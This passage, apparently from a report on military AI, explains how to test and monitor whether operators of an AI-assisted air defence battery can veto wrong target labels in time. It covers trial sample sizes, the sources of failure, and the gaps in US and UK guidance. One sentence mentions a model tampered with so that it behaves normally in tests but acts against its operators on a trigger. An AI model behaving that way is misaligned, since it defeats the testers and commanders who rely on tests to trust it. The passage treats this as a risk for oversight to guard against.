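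The operators in a trial should come from ordinary crews, and they should have used the monitor for weeks with false alarms as frequent as in real use. Most faults should come late in a shift, when radio calls and other tracks also need attention. Crews should know they are taking part in a trial, but not when a fault will come or what kind it will be. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, also requires such a trial to follow the military's rules on research with human participants.

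For each trial, the software should record these moments on a single clock:

- the fault begins
- the monitor raises the alert
- the alert appears on the console
- the operator looks at it
- the operator decides
- the operator presses the button
- the launcher confirms the hold

An eye tracker can record when the operator looks at an alert, although people can look at an alert without taking it in. The decision is harder to time because it happens in the operator's head. Testers can log which pages the operator opens, then ask right after the trial what the operator saw and thought.

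Measuring a monitor's false alarm rate takes long runs in which nothing goes wrong. If a monitor raises one false alarm a day on average, at random, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying silent for three days. Three silent days are therefore good evidence that the rate is no higher than one a day. To show that the rate is no higher than one a month, testers need three silent months. They can cover three months quickly by replaying recordings on many computers at once, but the recordings must include periods of jamming and crowded skies, when false alarms are probably most common.

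### How many trials are enough

If the battery's true success rate is *p*, its chance of succeeding in *n* independent trials in a row is *p*^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 95 per cent this gives 58.4, so the battery has to pass 59 trials without a failure. If the plan allows one failure, the condition becomes

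*p*^*n* + *n* × (1 − *p*) × *p*^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05,

where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure.

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The smallest test often fails good systems. A battery with a true success rate of 99 per cent would fail the 59-trial test about 45 per cent of the time, because that test allows no failures. It would fail the 93-trial test only about 24 per cent of the time, so a supplier who is confident in the system might prefer to pay for the longer test.

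Testers must choose the plan in advance. Suppose they aim for 59 clean trials, see one failure and then decide to continue to 93, allowing no second failure. A battery that responds in time in exactly 95 per cent of cases then has about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose nine faults in ten are easy, and operators stop all of the easy ones but only half of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 95 per cent, although the battery would shoot down the aircraft in half of the hard cases. To show a 95 per cent success rate for each of three kinds of fault, testers need at least 59 trials of each, or 177 in all.

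### Why repeated trials can mislead

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, like separate coin tosses. Ten trials with the same crew are not, because the crew has one level of training, one way of sharing the work and one opinion of the monitor. It also learns from each fault. Statisticians use a rough correction:

effective number of trials = number of trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

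where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *r* measures how alike the results from one crew are, from 0 to 1. Suppose six crews each complete ten trials without a failure, and *r* is 0.2. The 60 trials count as only about 21, which is enough to show a success rate of about 87 per cent. With two trials per crew, about 71 trials would count as 59, but testers would need 36 crews. The value of *r* is invented, and the correction is less reliable when failures are rare. Still, it is usually better to add crews than to repeat trials with the same ones. Testing a single crew 1,000 times would reveal very little about the next crew.

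Testing with frequent faults also makes operators look more alert than they will be in service. At one anomaly a month, 59 trials would take one battery nearly five years, so testers have to inject faults more often. With one fault in each eight-hour shift and one false alarm an hour, about one alert in nine is true, compared with about one in 760 in service, so operators in the trial will soon learn that the alerts are worth checking. The effect at a console could be small, since pilots in the flight simulator studies missed first surprises more often than later ones only when the surprises appeared outside the window, not inside the cockpit.

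The most informative trial is an operator's first fault after weeks of nothing but false alarms. Testing 59 operators from different crews once each would largely solve both problems, but few forces could spare so many. A plan that needs fewer operators gives each one a few faults and compares their response to the first with their responses to the rest. If operators respond more slowly to the first, testers should judge the battery on first faults alone, even though that leaves fewer trials.

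### Reading the failures

Suppose 59 operators each face one fault. The monitor is at its hourly setting, and the automatic hold is off so that the trial measures the operators. The table gives invented results. Its times come from one example of each outcome and are in seconds after the wrong label. The battery launches at 40 seconds.

| Outcome | Alert on console | Operator looks | Operator decides | Hold takes effect | Trials |
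|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 13 | 17 | 32 | 35 | 29 |
| No alert | None | – | – | – | 3 |
| Late detection | 27 | 31 | Not before launch | – | 17 |
| Unnoticed alert | 12 | 34 | Not before launch | – | 3 |
| Disbelieved alert | 12 | 15 | 21 (no veto) | – | 4 |
| Slow decision | 13 | 17 | 38 | 41 (too late) | 3 |

The battery prevented the harm in 29 of 59 trials, or 49 per cent, so it failed badly. The monitor caused 20 of the 30 failures by raising its alert too late or not at all. Even if the operators had prevented the harm in the other ten, the success rate would have risen only to 66 per cent. The designer should therefore improve the monitor before spending money on training or a new console.

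This result was predictable from simple arithmetic. At the hourly setting, the estimated chance of a late or missed warning was already 43 per cent. The monitor also misses 5 per cent of anomalies, so even with instant alerts and perfect operators, the battery would reach only 95 per cent, leaving no room for any other failure.

The main remedy for late detection is better evidence, such as a second sensor, because a lower threshold would add false alarms. An automatic hold would probably have saved most of the aircraft in the 17 late cases, but none in the three trials where the monitor detected nothing.

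In the case where the alert went unnoticed at first, the operator took 22 seconds to look at it. If the log shows that the operator was dealing with another aircraft, adding a second person may help. If nothing else was happening, the alert probably needs a stronger sound or a position closer to the track.

The operator who disbelieved the alert looked at it within 3 seconds and rejected it 6 seconds later. Disbelief like this calls for a more accurate monitor, or for evidence the operator can check beside the track, such as the friendly IFF reply. An automatic hold might not have saved the aircraft, because an operator who thinks an alert is false may release the hold.

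The slow operator believed the alert enough to investigate but needed 21 seconds to decide, and the veto took effect 1 second after launch. Putting the evidence in the alert and drilling crews in a fixed set of checks could save some of that time.

The designer should not read much into the difference between four disbelieved alerts and three slow decisions, since another 59 trials could easily produce more slow decisions than disbelieved alerts. After any repair, testers need to repeat the whole test with new operators, because the earlier successes came from a different system and no longer count.

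### What military guidance requires

American rules require testers to examine how operators react, but leave the time limit and the pass mark to each programme. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" to prevent unintended outcomes. The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating people and machine together, and simulations that cover rare and dangerous conditions. A fault-injection trial would fit these requirements well.

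The manual also lists response time and workload among its measures, but it defines response time as how quickly the system responds to the user, and workload as how much work the system can handle. A programme could report good figures for both without timing any operators.

Guidance for testing during development has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust is critical to avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as its performance deserves. The later guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that the department's models and measures for human-machine teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It recommends failure path testing, in which testers give the software invalid inputs or cut its network connection, then check its error messages, logs and recovery.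 Testers could use many of the same faults to measure how quickly a crew responds.

The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, and the autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. Neither would cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision aids either. They call for stress tests on simulated "military ranges" and evaluations under time pressure. Congress has provided for a standard framework for assessing military AI, but the Pentagon team responsible had not completed it when the paper was written.

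When a test finds a problem late in development, changing the design may be expensive. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software would catch such problems earlier. They traced two hypothetical programmes, one for an AI that recommends targets and one for a conventional flight planner, through the documents and decisions that the rules require before development begins. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

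Guidance on testing the targeting AI was explicit, provided the programme also used supplementary AI guidance, but guidance on human oversight was only partial. The main instruction for software purchases has no fixed step for checking, before the programme moves from planning to execution, that the system makes meaningful oversight technically possible. Whether this is checked therefore depends largely on the people running the programme thinking to do it.

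One analyst did all the rating, and the study covers planning rather than what programmes do in practice. Its list of documents also omits the 2024 testing manual, which fills part of the gap by requiring a plan to evaluate the human-machine team. But a programme can write that plan without checking whether its design leaves the operator enough time. Adding up the battery's time budget before signing a contract would take an afternoon and could show that a typical operator has no chance of responding in time.

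JSP 936 comes closer to requiring a sample size. Teams must set performance targets for AI components and show that they are met, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also test realistic edge cases and show that the AI behaves safely on inputs outside its intended conditions. Because the targets apply to AI components, a supplier could meet them by showing that the classifier and monitor are accurate, without testing whether operators respond in time. Users must take part in testing, but JSP 936 notes that the human-factors standards it relies on do not specifically address AI. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many supporting tools are still in development.

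It is unclear whether any armed force has injected faults into a real military AI and timed an ordinary crew's response. A force that had might keep the results secret, because they would show an enemy when that force's operators are slowest. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that military testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits together with its operators. The American think tank CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A buyer offered only accuracy figures for a monitor should therefore also ask for operators' response times.

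### Monitoring in service

Passing the trial shows only that the battery worked with the software, crews and conditions of that time. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the Pentagon's testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue that testing should continue throughout a system's life. A trial also covers only the faults that testers think to inject. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a more troubling possibility, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a particular trigger appears.

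The battery should keep the same time records in service as in the trial. Because the alert log doesn't include missed anomalies, someone also needs to review a sample of tracks that the AI labelled hostile without raising an alert, and compare those labels with what the force later learned about the aircraft.

A record free of friendly shootdowns is, on its own, weak evidence that operators respond in time. If the AI mislabels one friendly aircraft a month and the battery prevents 90 per cent of the resulting shootdowns, it has about a 28 per cent chance of going a year without shooting one down. Near misses are more common, so they reveal problems sooner. The log should record how many seconds remained when each veto took effect. If the usual margin falls from 5 seconds to 2, the commander has reason to act before the battery hits anyone.

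The false alarm rate can drift as the weather, enemy jamming or air traffic changes. A monitor that averages one false alarm an hour should raise about 168 a week. If they occur at random, nearly every week will have between about 130 and 207. If the rate rose to one and a half an hour, the weekly count would be about 252, well above that range. A daily count would often not show the same rise, because 36 false alarms in a day is still within the normal range for an average of 24. A sharp fall also needs investigating, since the monitor may have stopped detecting anything.

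After each update to the AI or the monitor, engineers should replay all the recorded anomalies and compare the detection delays with those from before the update. JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make an AI worse at things it used to do well. If the update changes the delays, the false alarm rate or the alert itself, engineers should also repeat the crew trial. An update could raise the average delay from 16 to 19 seconds and still be summarised as an improvement because it halved the false alarms. A typical operator's veto would then take effect at 42 seconds, 2 seconds after launch.

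The Department of Defense's testing manual requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting after a system enters service. Lugo and Davis found that the software purchasing guidance has no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining a model or reauthorising it. They warn that programmes may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. The battery's contract should therefore list the triggers, such as any new model version or two weeks in a row with more than 207 false alarms.

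Someone must also have the authority to withdraw the system. Under JSP 936, a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until the appropriate level of command has reviewed it. This is difficult when the site depends on the battery for protection, because a commander who expects an attack that night has a strong reason to wait for more evidence of a fault.

Partial withdrawal makes the decision easier. The commander could restore the last software version that passed the trial, or keep the radar running and require an operator's consent for every launch. The officer on duty should be able to order either step at once, without permission from the supplier or a distant headquarters. Returning the battery to automatic fire should require a new test and the approval of someone who does not command the site.
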